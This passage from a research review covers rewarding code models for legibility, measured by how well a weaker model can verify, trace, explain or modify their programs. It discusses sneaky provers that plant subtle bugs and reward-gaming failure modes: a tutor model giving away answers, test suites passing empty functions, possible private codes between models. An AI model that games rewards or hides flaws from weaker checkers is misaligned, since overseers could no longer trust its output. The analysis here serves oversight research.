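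*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) had 125 people check solutions to grade-school problems from the same family as OpenAI's. Most of the solutions in the collection contained a planted error, and participants had to identify the faulty step. They scored 73.5% and took 64.7 seconds per problem with ordinary step-by-step text, compared with 85.6% and 57.9 seconds with an interactive diagram of the same reasoning. The tasks differed, so these scores can't be compared directly with OpenAI's. But they suggest that a better presentation can help people more than ordinary worked solutions do, and the helpful prover only matched the legibility of those.

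### The distance from arithmetic to code

Kirchner and colleagues illustrate the legibility problem with a sorting routine that sacrifices readability for brevity and speed, but their experiment contains no code. They say they would like to try coding tasks, and they acknowledge that their one dataset is relatively easy and its solutions quite standardised.

A typical solution has a few steps, each using the result of the one before, and a person can read most of it in 45 seconds. A larger program has functions that call one another and conditions that matter only for certain inputs. Its reader has to decide which parts to examine, and choosing well may matter as much as having clear individual lines.

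Correctness is also harder to establish for code. Each grade-school problem has one known answer, but hidden tests cover only some of a program's inputs. The function `is_leap_year` passes any set of tests that leaves out years like 1900, so the training would label it correct. The verifier would learn from that error, and an experimenter who used the same tests to score people would mark a programmer who spotted the bug as wrong.

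The researchers limit their claims to subjects in which people can justify an answer in ordinary language. A worked solution does this by giving the reason for each step. Code consists of instructions, and any reasons are in comments and names, which can mislead a reader, as the name `is_leap_year` does.

The contractors' task was also narrower than a programmer's. They could mark a solution false because it looked suspicious, without finding the flaw. A programmer who reviews a change usually has to find the bug and often has to fix it, and the campaign didn't measure either skill.

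Most adults can do grade-school arithmetic. The contractors struggled because they were short of time, and many could have solved the problems themselves with a few more minutes. Programmers who review code from a more capable model may face problems they couldn't solve in any reasonable amount of time. The 45-second limit is a way to imitate that situation, but readers who are short of time may need different help from the text than readers who lack the skill to solve the problem.

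## How can a weaker model's success with code be turned into a reward?

OpenAI's contractors only judged whether solutions were correct. A developer can have a model reader verify, explain or modify a program, or predict its output, because running a program can check the result of each task.

### Verify

The reader gets a program and a written specification of what the program should do. Without running any code, it judges whether the program meets the specification. Hidden tests determine the right answer.

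The developer has to include wrong programs, because a reader that approved everything would score perfectly on correct ones. In the prover-verifier game, the sneaky prover writes them. A simpler method is to plant a bug, such as a `<` in place of a `<=`, in a copy of a correct program and run the tests to confirm that the copy fails. The score can then be the share of correct programs the reader accepts minus the share of faulty copies it accepts. A reader that accepts 80% of the correct programs and 70% of the faulty copies scores 0.10, and one that guesses scores about zero.

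Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, tested how well four models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters could judge whether Java functions were correct. None was usable until the researchers fine-tuned it on about 19,500 programs that tests had already marked right or wrong. The fine-tuned models agreed with the tests moderately well, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.45 and 0.57, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4.1-mini, a larger commercial model, reached 0.54 without fine-tuning.

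Many of the errors have little to do with how clearly the code is written. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) examined correct programs that model judges had wrongly rejected, and traced 27% of these failures to ambiguous requirements and only 19% to misread code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that the five models it tested also leaned towards rejection. When Mistral-Small-3.1-24B had to judge and explain solutions to a set of introductory problems, it accepted about 7% of the wrong solutions but rejected 48% of the correct ones. A writer model could therefore produce clearer code and still have it wrongly rejected.

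Like the contractors, a model reader can judge code correctly without finding the bug. To separate understanding from luck, *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* paired correct programs with a mutated copy and a rewritten copy that behaves the same. A reader that understands the code should reject only the mutated copy.

### Predict

The weaker model gets the program and a new input, and has to give the exact output. Running the program produces the right answer, so the developer can easily create more questions. CRUXEval, a benchmark of this kind, consists of 800 short Python functions, each with an input and its output, according to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025). It leaves out functions that involve randomness, heavy computation or arithmetic, so a wrong answer is more likely to come from failing to follow the program than from an arithmetic mistake.

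The difficulty of predicting a program's output depends on the input as well as the code. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), the best model setting predicted 93.0% of outputs correctly on shorter inputs and 77.0% on longer ones. It predicted the program's state partway through correctly less than 66% of the time. Even a clearly written loop is tedious to trace over a thousand records, so a reward based on Predict can favour programs that do little computation over programs that are clear.

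The developer also has to decide whether the reader may reason before it answers. *CodeCrash* (2025) tests models both ways, asking either for only the output value or for step-by-step execution first. Reasoning usually raises accuracy but makes each attempt longer. If the reader answers directly, the developer can skip sampling and compute the probability that the reader assigns to the correct output, which gives a graded score from a single reading of the program.

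*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) uses a similar signal to train models that write explanations. The teacher's reward depends on the probability a student model assigns to the known solution after reading the explanation. An explanation could score well by repeating the solution, so the method adds a term that checks whether each step makes sense to the student. For code, the simplest version of this trick is a comment that states the answer, which can be prevented by drawing the input after the writer model has finished.

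Predict doesn't measure whether the reader knows what the program is for. A reader could work through the binary arithmetic in `f`, the compact leap-year function, and get the right result for 1900 without noticing that the function concerns calendars. A reader could also recognise its purpose and answer from what it knows about leap years, without following the code.

### Explain

A weaker model reads the program without its specification and writes a description of it. A second model, which never sees the program, writes a new one from that description, and the developer runs the original program's tests on the new program. The score is the share of new programs that pass.

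Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, use this round trip to compare models. They limit each description to 128 characters, so the model has to compress what it understood. Without a limit, it could recite the code for the second model to copy, and they expect models trained on the round trip to learn to do this. If the reader, the model that describes the code, is frozen and only the writer is trained, training does not push the reader to recite. A limit is still useful because the reader could paraphrase a program line by line without understanding it, and the second model could reconstruct the program from that.

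A rebuild can fail even when the code is clear, because the reader may have described the program badly or the second model may have misread a good description. *Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (2026) deliberately uses such failures. It turns programs into descriptions and back into code to create altered versions, which testers can use to check whether a set of tests catches the change. The model must describe a function's general goal and leave out implementation details, which are then easily lost in the rebuild.

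Explain also rewards programs with a familiar purpose. If the reader describes `f` as "checks whether a year is a leap year", the second model can recall the calendar rule and pass every test. But the reader may have guessed that purpose from the numbers 3, 15 and 25 without understanding the binary trick.

### Modify

The reader gets the program and a change request and edits the code. One group of hidden tests checks the new behaviour, and another checks that behaviour the request didn't change still works. The attempt succeeds if the edited program passes both groups.

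The developer should choose the change request after the writer model has finished, so that the writer model can't prepare for it, for example by including the new feature in advance. *MaintainCoder* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from four kinds of request: adding a feature that uses the existing code, changing the inputs or outputs, switching to a different data structure, and handling new errors. GPT-4o drafted the solutions and tests for over 500 modified problems, and human experts corrected the ones that failed.

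Wang and colleagues define maintainability as the expected cost of all future changes, with later changes counting for less. No one can measure that directly, so they average the cost of several possible first changes. This average misses code that is easy to change once but becomes tangled after five edits.

Modify measures the code's effect only if everything else stays the same. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They removed function bodies from real projects and had an AI agent rewrite them, keeping only versions that restored the old behaviour without already solving the next task. An agent then attempted that next task twice, once starting from the AI-written code and once from the original developers' code. Across four models and four benchmarks, it did worse on the AI-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons,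 by up to 13.1 percentage points.

Standard measures of complexity, such as the number of separate paths through a function, generally didn't explain the difference. The clearest signs were small changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors. This is a reason to have a reader work with the code instead of rewarding the writer model for a low complexity score. But Modify also tests the reader's programming skill, since a weak reader may understand a program and still fail to write the change.

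### Success with the code minus success without it

Suppose the weaker model completes 70% of the changes to one program and 40% of the changes to another. The first program may be more legible, or it may do an easier job that the weaker model could have programmed unaided. The raw success rate reflects both the weaker model's own skill and the help it gets from the code.

Allamanis and colleagues ran into this problem in the round trip. On one benchmark, Gemini Nano 2 rebuilt 18.9% of programs and a version of PaLM 2-S rebuilt 18.3%, which makes them look about equally good at describing code. When the researchers replaced the descriptions with the comment "TODO: Implement.", Gemini Nano 2 rebuilt 15.2% of the programs and the PaLM model rebuilt 8.5%. So the descriptions added 3.7 percentage points for Gemini and 9.8 for PaLM.

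The same subtraction works for code. Call the problem *x* and the program *z*. Let *s* be 1 if an attempt by the reader succeeds and 0 if it fails. With *k* attempts that use the program and *m* attempts without it, the gain is

$$G(x,z) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i(x,z) \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j(x,\varnothing)$$

where ∅ means that the reader doesn't get the program. What it gets instead depends on the task. For Modify, it gets the specification and the change request and writes the whole program from scratch. For Predict, it gets the specification and the input. For Explain, the second model gets an uninformative description. Verify needs no separate baseline if the score already subtracts the faulty copies that the reader accepts.

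Ge, Li and Huang (2025), in *WST*, used this formula to train a small model that writes instructions for a larger one. They calculated the gain as the larger model's average score over 10 attempts with the instructions minus its average over 10 attempts without them. The gain can be negative. In their experiments, instructions from a stronger off-the-shelf model slightly lowered the larger model's scores on two benchmarks. Code that misleads its reader would also produce a negative gain.

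If the reader succeeds 90% of the time without the program, even perfect code can raise its success rate by only 10 percentage points. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) train AI tutors on simulated students and divide any positive gain by the room for improvement, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 75%. This division magnifies noise when there is little room for improvement. They also discard problems on which the student's starting success rate is too high or too low. A developer training a code model could likewise discard requests that the reader nearly always or never completes from scratch.

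Subtracting the baseline makes less difference in some training algorithms, such as the commonly used GRPO, which compares several solutions to the same problem. These solutions share a baseline, so subtracting it doesn't change the differences between their rewards. Subtracting it still matters when the developer compares rewards across problems. It also matters when some solutions receive a fixed penalty, because it changes the gap between that penalty and the other rewards.

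### Paying only for code that works

A gain on its own would sometimes favour wrong code. The function `is_leap_year`, which omits the century rule, is shorter than a correct version, and the reader may find it easier to explain or to change. The writer model should earn nothing for that simplicity. The combined reward therefore starts with a check on correctness:

$$R(x,z) = \begin{cases} G(x,z) & \text{if } z \text{ passes its own hidden tests}\\ -P & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

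The penalty *P* should be greater than 1 because a gain can't fall below −1. Even a correct program that the reader struggles with then earns more than any wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues' theorem imposes this rule on the prover's reward.

The alternative is a weighted sum of the two rewards. Masud and colleagues warn that such sums are sensitive to the weights and scales of the rewards, and that the goals can conflict. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), adding a reward for correct formatting to a reward for passing tests lowered one model's score on the HumanEval benchmark from 53.9% to 48.0%, and on a harder benchmark from 14.9% to 8.9%. Extra signals did help another model that earned little from the tests alone. Masud and colleagues recommend a correctness filter when the task is to write new programs. They cite Posterior-GRPO, which rewards good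 reasoning only when the resulting code runs correctly.

Macina and colleagues use almost the same kind of reward. The tutor's reward is the student's gain on a new problem, but only if everything the tutor said was correct and it didn't hand over the solution. Otherwise it gets a fixed penalty. When the researchers removed these two conditions, the tutor gave the solution away in 61% of conversations, although the student's gain stayed the same. The student couldn't see the tutor's words during the final test, so giving away the answer neither raised nor lowered the reward. Optimising the gain doesn't remove a fault that doesn't lower it, so the developer has to penalise the fault directly.

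Evidence from software maintenance also supports checking correctness first. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, had agents make a series of changes to 50 Python projects. The agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer later tasks when building on their own earlier changes than when building on the developers'. But when the agents' code passed all the earlier tests and the next task wasn't already solved, they did 2.7 points better on their own code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 6.1). Without a check on correctness, a Modify reward might mostly measure bugs that the reader inherited.

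The reliability of the check depends on the tests. Crupi and colleagues inspected 230 Java problems from CoderEval, a benchmark that takes functions from real projects. An empty function passed the tests in 9 of them, and a function that returned a fixed value passed in 17 more. In another 20, the reference solution failed its own tests. A writer model trained on problems whose tests accept an empty function would earn a legibility reward for code that does nothing, because such code passes the tests and is easy to understand.

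Kirchner and colleagues suspected that training with a similar rule, CGC, went badly because the rule led the helpful and sneaky roles to write in different styles. That explanation doesn't apply when there is only one role, but training without a sneaky role also gives less protection against code that exploits the reader's weaknesses.

### An invented example

An online shop needs a function that totals an order in cents. Orders above 10,000 cents get a tenth off, and orders below 5,000 cents pay 500 for shipping. Both of these versions are correct:

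```python
def t(o):
    return (s := sum(p * q for p, q in o)) - s // 10 * (s > 10000) + 500 * (s < 5000)

def order_total(items):
    subtotal = sum(price * quantity for price, quantity in items)
    discount = subtotal // 10 if subtotal > 10000 else 0
    shipping = 500 if subtotal < 5000 else 0
    return subtotal - discount + shipping
```

A change request might say that members get free shipping or that gift cards don't count towards the discount. Current models could probably make either change to a function this short, so this example uses two much longer hypothetical programs in the same two styles. Its figures are made up. The reader attempts 16 changes to each program and the same 16 changes from scratch.

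| Starting point | Changes completed | Success | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 4 of 16 | 0.25 | n/a |
| Compressed program | 5 of 16 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Program in named steps | 11 of 16 | 0.69 | 0.44 |

The combined reward pays 0.06 for the compressed program and 0.44 for the one in named steps.

These figures come from only 16 attempts each, and another 16 would give somewhat different ones. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies for this reason. Both gains subtract the same baseline, so the baseline cancels out of the difference between them, which is 0.375. If each attempt is independent, the standard error of that difference is

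$$\sqrt{\frac{0.31 \times 0.69}{16} + \frac{0.69 \times 0.31}{16}} \approx 0.16$$

The difference is therefore about 2.3 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence that the program in named steps is easier for this reader to change. The compressed program's gain of 0.06 also has a standard error of about 0.16, so 16 attempts are too few to tell whether that program helps the reader, does nothing or slightly hinders it.

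With fewer attempts the reward often favours the wrong program. If the reader's true success rates were exactly 5/16 and 11/16, the outcomes would be:

| Attempts per program | Standard error of the difference | Named steps score higher | Tie | Compressed scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 47% | 43% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 78% | 15% | 7% |
| 16 | 0.16 | 98% | 1% | 1% |

Most pairs of programs will differ by less than this. To make a difference of 0.10 twice as large as its standard error, the reader would need about 170 attempts on each program. A difference of 0.05 would take about 690. Differences of this size are realistic, since Patel and colleagues found average gaps between agents' and developers' code that ranged from about 4 points for bug fixes to 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). But their readers were strong agents, and a weaker reader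 might be more sensitive to the difference.

Training can work even when some rewards are wrong, though learning is slower. The errors don't consistently favour one style, so they average out over many programs, and the model can learn to prefer named steps even with only four attempts per reward. Ge and colleagues used 10 attempts for each reward and Macina and colleagues used 16. These numbers work for differences as large as the one in the example but not for small ones.

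Sixteen attempts at different change requests test a program more broadly than 16 attempts at one request, which would measure that request well but reveal little about any other. If the weaker model attempts the same 16 requests on both programs, some of the variation in difficulty cancels out, and the comparison becomes a little more precise than the formula suggests.

The size of the penalty determines how much correctness training can sacrifice for legibility. Suppose the writer model passes the hidden tests 90% of the time when it writes compressed code but only 80% of the time when it writes in named steps. With a penalty of 1, its average reward is −0.04 for compressed code and 0.15 for named steps, so training favours named steps. With a penalty of 5, the averages are −0.44 and −0.65, so training favours compressed code. The average rewards are equal at a penalty of about 2.9. The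 correctness check prevents any single wrong program from outscoring a correct one, but training can still reduce accuracy on average in exchange for legibility.

### Cost, noise and likeness to human work

| Reader task | Work for each attempt | Main sources of noise | Closest human activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify | One short judgment | Unclear specifications and a habit of rejecting correct code | Approving a change in code review |
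| Predict | One short answer, or a longer trace | Long inputs and slips while tracing | Following a value through the code while debugging |
| Explain | A description, a new program and a test run | Errors by two models | Learning an unfamiliar program or documenting it |
| Modify | An edited program and two groups of tests | The choice of request and the reader's programming skill | Maintaining software |

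Predict probably takes the least compute to give a steady signal. The developer can generate many inputs for each program and, if the reader answers directly, compute the probability of a correct answer instead of counting successes. Verify takes almost as little compute to run, but the developer first has to supply wrong programs and probably fine-tune the reader. Explain needs two models for each attempt, and the developer can't tell from the score which of them made the mistake.

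Modify comes closest to programmers' actual work, and hidden tests can score it without any judgment of style. It also takes the most compute, because every attempt produces a whole edited program, and on a real project the reader may have to search through many files first. A developer could train on Predict and run Modify only occasionally, to check whether programs that are easier to trace are also easier to change. For example, a program with every value written directly into it can be easier to trace than one that reads them from a settings file, but it may be harder to change because the same value can appear in many places.

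## What has been tried on code so far?

Researchers have tested several parts of this reward on code, mostly one at a time. The readers in their experiments include small models, models as strong as the writer and, in one study, human programmers.

### A weak model judging programs with help

Hammond and Adam-Day came closest to running a prover-verifier game on code. They drew two solutions to each problem from APPS, a collection of Python challenges with human-written solutions and test cases. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, put a subtle bug into one of the two. The median bug changed seven characters. They checked that the altered program was still valid Python and failed at least one test.

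GPT-4o-mini also served as the verifier. Its task, called Verify above, was to decide whether a program met its specification, and it discussed the program with the prover, the larger GPT-4o. The researchers compared several sets of rules. In one, the prover sent a single message, as in the game of Anil and colleagues. In another, the verifier questioned one prover over several turns. In a third, it questioned two provers that couldn't communicate with each other. The researchers trained provers and verifiers in eight rounds, each time fine-tuning them from scratch on conversations from all earlier rounds.

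The two versions with questioning raised the verifier's accuracy most, by around 11% compared with a verifier trained alone. The researchers also ran each test program through the game ten times and counted the programs that the verifier misjudged every time. This count was much lower for most versions than for the lone verifier, and lowest for the version with two provers.

Part of the 11% gain may reflect a poorly trained baseline rather than the stronger model's help. The verifier without a prover accepted few programs at the start and was trained only on the cases it had judged correctly. Few of those were acceptances, so it learned to reject even more. Replacing some of the verifiers' guesses with the true answer during training greatly raised its accuracy but changed the accuracy of verifiers with provers little.

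The provers also had no control over the code they argued about, which people had written. So the experiment shows that a conversation can help a weak model check a program, but not that a writer model can learn to make programs easier to check. No people judged the programs.

### Programs that people can repair

In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) changed the code itself and tested it with human readers. GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems, then split each one into smaller functions and described what each was for. The split program had to give the same outputs as the original on the test cases, so programmers were repairing essentially the same faults in either version.

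They scored each version by its assistive value, which combines how well people repair it with how fast:

$$\eta(A_d) = \int_0^T \mathrm{eval}(A_d^t)\, dt$$

Here *A*<sub>d</sub><sup>t</sup> is the program after a person has worked on it for time *t*, and eval is the share of tests it passes. Suppose a program initially passes 40% of its tests and a person has 60 minutes to work on it. If the person makes no progress until minute 10 and then fixes everything, the value is 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 50 = 54. If the fix comes at minute 40, the value is 36.

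The researchers had people repair several versions of each program and explain how the split had helped or hindered them. Instead of using reinforcement learning, they chose five pairs of better and worse splits from these records and put them in the model's prompt as examples. GPT-4 then criticised each new split, revised it, and ranked the candidates.

Thirty Python programmers took part in the 177-hour study. Eleven were experts, including six medallists from national or international olympiads. For the main comparison, the researchers sampled 30 of the problems that the model's program had failed. The table gives the share of programs that passed every test after repair.

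| Programmers | Original program | Split program |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |

Both groups gained 33.3 percentage points, or ten more programs out of 30. Non-experts also needed 12 minutes instead of 40 to get their programs to pass 68% of the tests on average. The split helped little on problems that non-experts could repair in under 25 minutes, but a lot on those that took them more than 40 minutes.

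Some splits helped because they made an omission visible. One program had the functions `check_zero_piles` and `check_same_piles`, each for a special case, and programmers who saw them soon noticed that a third case was missing. `is_leap_year` contains no such hint. A mechanical rule that turned every loop and "if" statement into its own function helped people less than the learned splits did. The researchers didn't test the functions and their descriptions separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

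The study's results are also a strong reason to score performance instead of opinion. When people picked the more helpful of two versions without repairing them, their choices matched the actual repair results 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. Predictions based on cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a program, matched 48.4% of the time. GPT-4's predictions matched 78.1% of the time after it saw examples from the repair records.

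Splitting the programs helped models too. When GPT-4 tried to repair its own APPS programs, 18.3% of the originals and 21.7% of the split versions passed every test afterward, a difference of four programs out of 120. When GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model, judged whether GPT-4's programs were correct, splitting them raised its reported accuracy from 6.1% to 22.4%. Those figures match 6 and 22 of the 98 programs that GPT-4 got wrong, so they seem to count only the faulty programs that GPT-3.5 caught, and not the correct ones it rejected. A model that rejected more split programs, whether or not they were correct, would show the same improvement.

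Wen and colleagues later trained a Code-LLaMA model to imitate the chosen splits, and its splits helped more than those GPT-4 wrote without the repair examples. Of these experiments, this comes closest to training a model to write code that people can work with. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test subtle errors that people tend to overlook. The results therefore show that people could more easily fix programs already known to be wrong, but not whether they would notice a bug in a program that looked fine.

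### Rewards for comments and descriptions

Researchers have used reinforcement learning to reward a model for writing text that helps a second model work with code. In *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write review comments on proposed code changes. Their example of an unhelpful comment is "The code is unnecessarily complex and not well-written", which may be true but doesn't tell the programmer what to change.

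CoRAL uses two copies of CodeLlama-7B. One copy reads a code change and writes a comment. The other, fine-tuned to revise code, reads the change and the comment and edits the code. The first copy earns more reward when the edited code is closer to the developer's actual revision. The data came from 176,616 rounds of review on public GitHub projects in nine programming languages. A penalty kept the comment writer close to its starting point, because otherwise it might have produced meaningless text that scored well.

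The average similarity between the second model's edits and the developers' rose from 0.77 to 0.84. The comments also became slightly more like those that human reviewers had written for the same changes. Their median BLEU score, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 7.05 to 8.67 with the reward based on the second model's success. It reached only 7.68 with a reward for matching the meaning of the human comment. This is mild evidence that the first reward didn't lead to a private code between the two models, although all of these BLEU scores are low.

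The evidence about people is weak. OpenAI's o3-mini compared 1,000 pairs of comments and chose CoRAL's over those of the same model without reinforcement learning in 70% of them, and the reverse in 25%. A human judge compared 100 pairs and made the same choice as o3-mini on 76. The judge was giving an opinion about usefulness, and judgments of that kind did no better than chance in the study by Wen and colleagues. No developers tried to revise code using the comments.

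CoRAL also leaves out two parts of the reward described earlier. Its reader has the same size and design as its writer, so there is no deliberate capability gap. The reward also doesn't subtract the score the reader would have got without the comment, so much of the starting score of 0.77 may come from parts of the code that didn't need to change.

Rewarding text about code for its usefulness predates today's language models. *CoaCor* (2019) used reinforcement learning to train a model to describe code snippets, rewarding it when a search system could use the description to find the right snippet. The descriptions became more detailed and improved existing search models. But a description can help search without helping anyone understand the code, for instance by listing every technical term that could be associated with the snippet.

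The round trip in the Explain task would be a more demanding reward, since a second model has to rebuild the program. Allamanis and colleagues used it only to evaluate models. Across seven models on the HumanEval benchmark, the share of programs a model could rebuild had a correlation of 0.96 with its score on ordinary programming tests. The strongest model, DeepSeekCoder-33B, solved 75.6% of the original problems and rebuilt 40.2% of the programs. The weakest, a version of PaLM 2-S, solved 19.5% and rebuilt 8.3%.

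These results compare different models on the same human-written programs. A developer measuring legibility would instead give the same model different programs. The high correlation suggests that a round-trip score depends heavily on the model's programming skill, which is a reason for caution when using it to measure legibility. Allamanis and colleagues also used one model both to describe and to rebuild the code. They worried that if one model's descriptions confused another, the score would misrepresent both. Using a weak model to describe the code and a strong one to rebuild it would bring that problem back.

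A related reward has worked in chemistry. In *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained a model to translate between chemical representations, rewarding it based on how probable the original input was given its output. The model could have cheated by copying the input, but the researchers prevented this with a second reward for the correct output format, scaled so that a badly formatted output could never earn more than a well-formatted one. The same method might stop a model from copying code into its description, if a program can detect the copying.

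### Agents that extend earlier code

Most of the recent work uses the Modify task, with an AI agent as the reader. The experiments use the results to evaluate agents, not to train them.

Pan and colleagues found that agents did worse when they built on their own earlier changes, mostly because of mistakes in those changes. In one case, an agent's first change split some input into lines incorrectly. The agent reused the faulty logic in the next task and failed, but it succeeded when it started from the developers' version instead. Across the study, two-thirds of the projects that agents had changed themselves already failed at least one earlier test before the next task began. Agents working from those projects solved the next task 7.6 percentage points less often than agents working from the developers' code, and only 1.9% of their attempts ended with every earlier test passing as well.

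The disadvantage disappeared among inherited projects that passed all their earlier tests. In those projects, agents tended to do better and use less text when their earlier changes had touched the functions that the next task needed to modify. The researchers call this finding exploratory. It may mean that agents benefit from finding code they would have written themselves, which would not necessarily make the code clearer to a person.

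Patel and colleagues, by contrast, still found a gap among agent-written code that passed its tests. The tasks may explain the difference. Half of the developers' changes used by Pan and colleagues involved 17 lines or fewer. In SWE-Bench Pro, where Patel and colleagues found their largest gap, the later changes touched more than five files on average. Some of the other gaps rest on little data, such as GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points on one benchmark, which amounts to two tasks out of 16.

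Part of the gap also came from behaviour that the tests missed. When some information is missing, for example, the human version of a function might stop with an error, while the agent's version carries on with an empty value. Both pass the tests, but the next task can fail because it relies on the error. When the agent changed how the code checked inputs or handled errors, the odds that only the attempt on human code would succeed were 1.83 times as high. But a model acting as judge traced only about a fifth of the failures it examined to such a change directly. Better tests would remove some of the remaining difference, and it would be a mistake to design a reward that treats the difference as a matter of clarity.

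Other benchmarks follow code through a longer series of changes. *SWE-CI* (2026) scores the project after each change and combines the scores into a weighted average. The weights are γ, γ², γ³ and so on, with γ at least 1, so later changes count at least as much as earlier ones. Suppose one agent scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 over three changes, and another scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Both have an ordinary average of 0.6, but with γ = 2 their weighted averages are 0.47 and 0.64, so the agent whose project held up better gets the higher score.

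*SlopCodeBench* (2026) also has agents extend their own code as the requirements change. Its specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so each agent has to choose a design and then build on it. Besides correctness, the benchmark measures how verbose the code becomes and how far its structure deteriorates. *Needle in the Repo* (2026) uses 21 fixed C++ exercises instead of a later agent to test for specific weaknesses, such as code that would need unnecessary changes to support a new type of data. Fixed checks give more consistent results than an agent's success does, but they can find only the weaknesses their designers thought of.

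In all of these experiments on repeated changes, the reader is either the agent that wrote the code or a fixed check. In *AgentBaton* (2026), a strong model starts a programming task and hands it partway through to a smaller reader, Qwen 3.8 27B. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol had written an implementation and tests by the 45% mark, but file paths containing spaces still caused a failure, and Qwen couldn't finish the task from there. By the 60% mark, GPT-5.6 Sol had reproduced and fixed the failure, and Qwen succeeded. The later handover made the remaining work easier, but that doesn't show that the code was clearer. A Modify reward avoids this problem by having the reader attempt the same change on every version of a finished program.

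How well a handover works also depends on which model takes over. In *Handoff Debt* (2026), Qwen, Gemma and Devstral models took over one another's interrupted coding tasks in 6,120 runs. With every pairing, the new model needed fewer steps when it could also see a record of the previous model's actions. But the most useful handover format varied with the model that took over. A writer model trained to suit one reader model could therefore learn what helps that reader in particular.

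### What no study has combined

| Study | Reader and task | Use of the signal | Test with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond and Adam-Day | Weaker model, Verify | Trained the verifier and the provers that advise it | None |
| Wen and colleagues | People, repairing code | Selected examples, then trained a model by imitation | 30 programmers repaired programs |
| Ben Sghaier and colleagues | Model of equal size, Modify | Trained a comment writer | Opinions on 100 pairs of comments |
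| Allamanis and colleagues | Same model, Explain | Measured models | None |
| Pan and colleagues | Same agent, Modify | Measured agents | None |
| Patel and colleagues | Same agent, Modify | Measured agents | None |

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have trained a model to write code by rewarding it when a weaker model could use that code successfully, and then tested whether programmers understood the result better. Patel and colleagues considered having people make the later changes to agent-written code but did not, because they would have had to recruit many developers. Of these studies, only the OpenAI experiment by Kirchner and colleagues combined a weak-model reward with a human test, and it used arithmetic problems.

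In the strongest result with human readers, Wen and colleagues chose versions of programs that helped people and found that these also helped models. The proposed training would do the reverse, choosing versions that help a weak model in the hope that they also help people. GPT-3.5 did correctly predict, 62.5% of the time, which of two versions people would repair more successfully. But it did so only after seeing examples of human repairs, and this doesn't show that it would repair the same version more successfully itself. The missing comparison would be fairly easy to run. GPT-3.5 could try to repair both versions of each program, and the researchers could check whether it did better on the same version as people did.

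## Do language models and people find the same code hard?

A weak model can stand in for human readers only if both mostly struggle with the same code. Wen and colleagues left open whether the splits that helped people also helped models. Other researchers have compared people and models more closely and found that both do worse when the order of execution is tangled, while misleading names seem to hurt models more.

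### Atoms of confusion

An atom of confusion is a very small piece of valid code that programmers often misread and that has a clearer equivalent. Gopstein and colleagues introduced the idea in 2017, after asking programmers to work out by hand what short snippets do. These two pieces of Java do the same calculation, and the first contains an atom:

```java
int R = 3 + V1++;
```

```java
int R = 3 + V1;
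V1++;
```

The `++` after `V1` adds one to `V1`, but only after the calculation has used the old value. If `V1` starts at 4, both versions set `R` to 7 and `V1` to 5. A reader who adds the one first will think `R` is 8.

Atoms of confusion suit a comparison of people and models because the confusing and clear versions of the code differ only in how they are written. They are also common. Van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor (2026) note in *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* that in 14 large C and C++ projects, an atom appears every 23 lines on average, and bug fixes are 1.25 times as likely as other changes to remove one.

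### Perplexity and brain responses

A language model reads code as a sequence of tokens, which are words, symbols or fragments of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity turns these probabilities into a measure of surprise. For a single token, it is one divided by the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a perplexity of 100. For a sequence *T* of *n* tokens, perplexity is the geometric mean of these values:

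$$\mathrm{PPL}(T) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\Pr(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})}\right)^{1/n}$$

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.01 have a joint perplexity of about 6, so an average can hide one very surprising token.

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, calculated the perplexity of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open code model, on 72 pairs of confusing and clean Java snippets. In one pair, the confusing version has a decrement, which subtracts one from a variable, inside a larger expression, and the highest perplexity of any token there is 555. The clean version puts the decrement in its own statement, where the highest perplexity is 1. Across all pairs, the difference was moderate when the researchers took the highest value within the atom, meaning the confusing construct or its clean equivalent (an effect size of 0.45,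 where 0 means no difference), and smaller when they averaged over the whole snippet (0.25).

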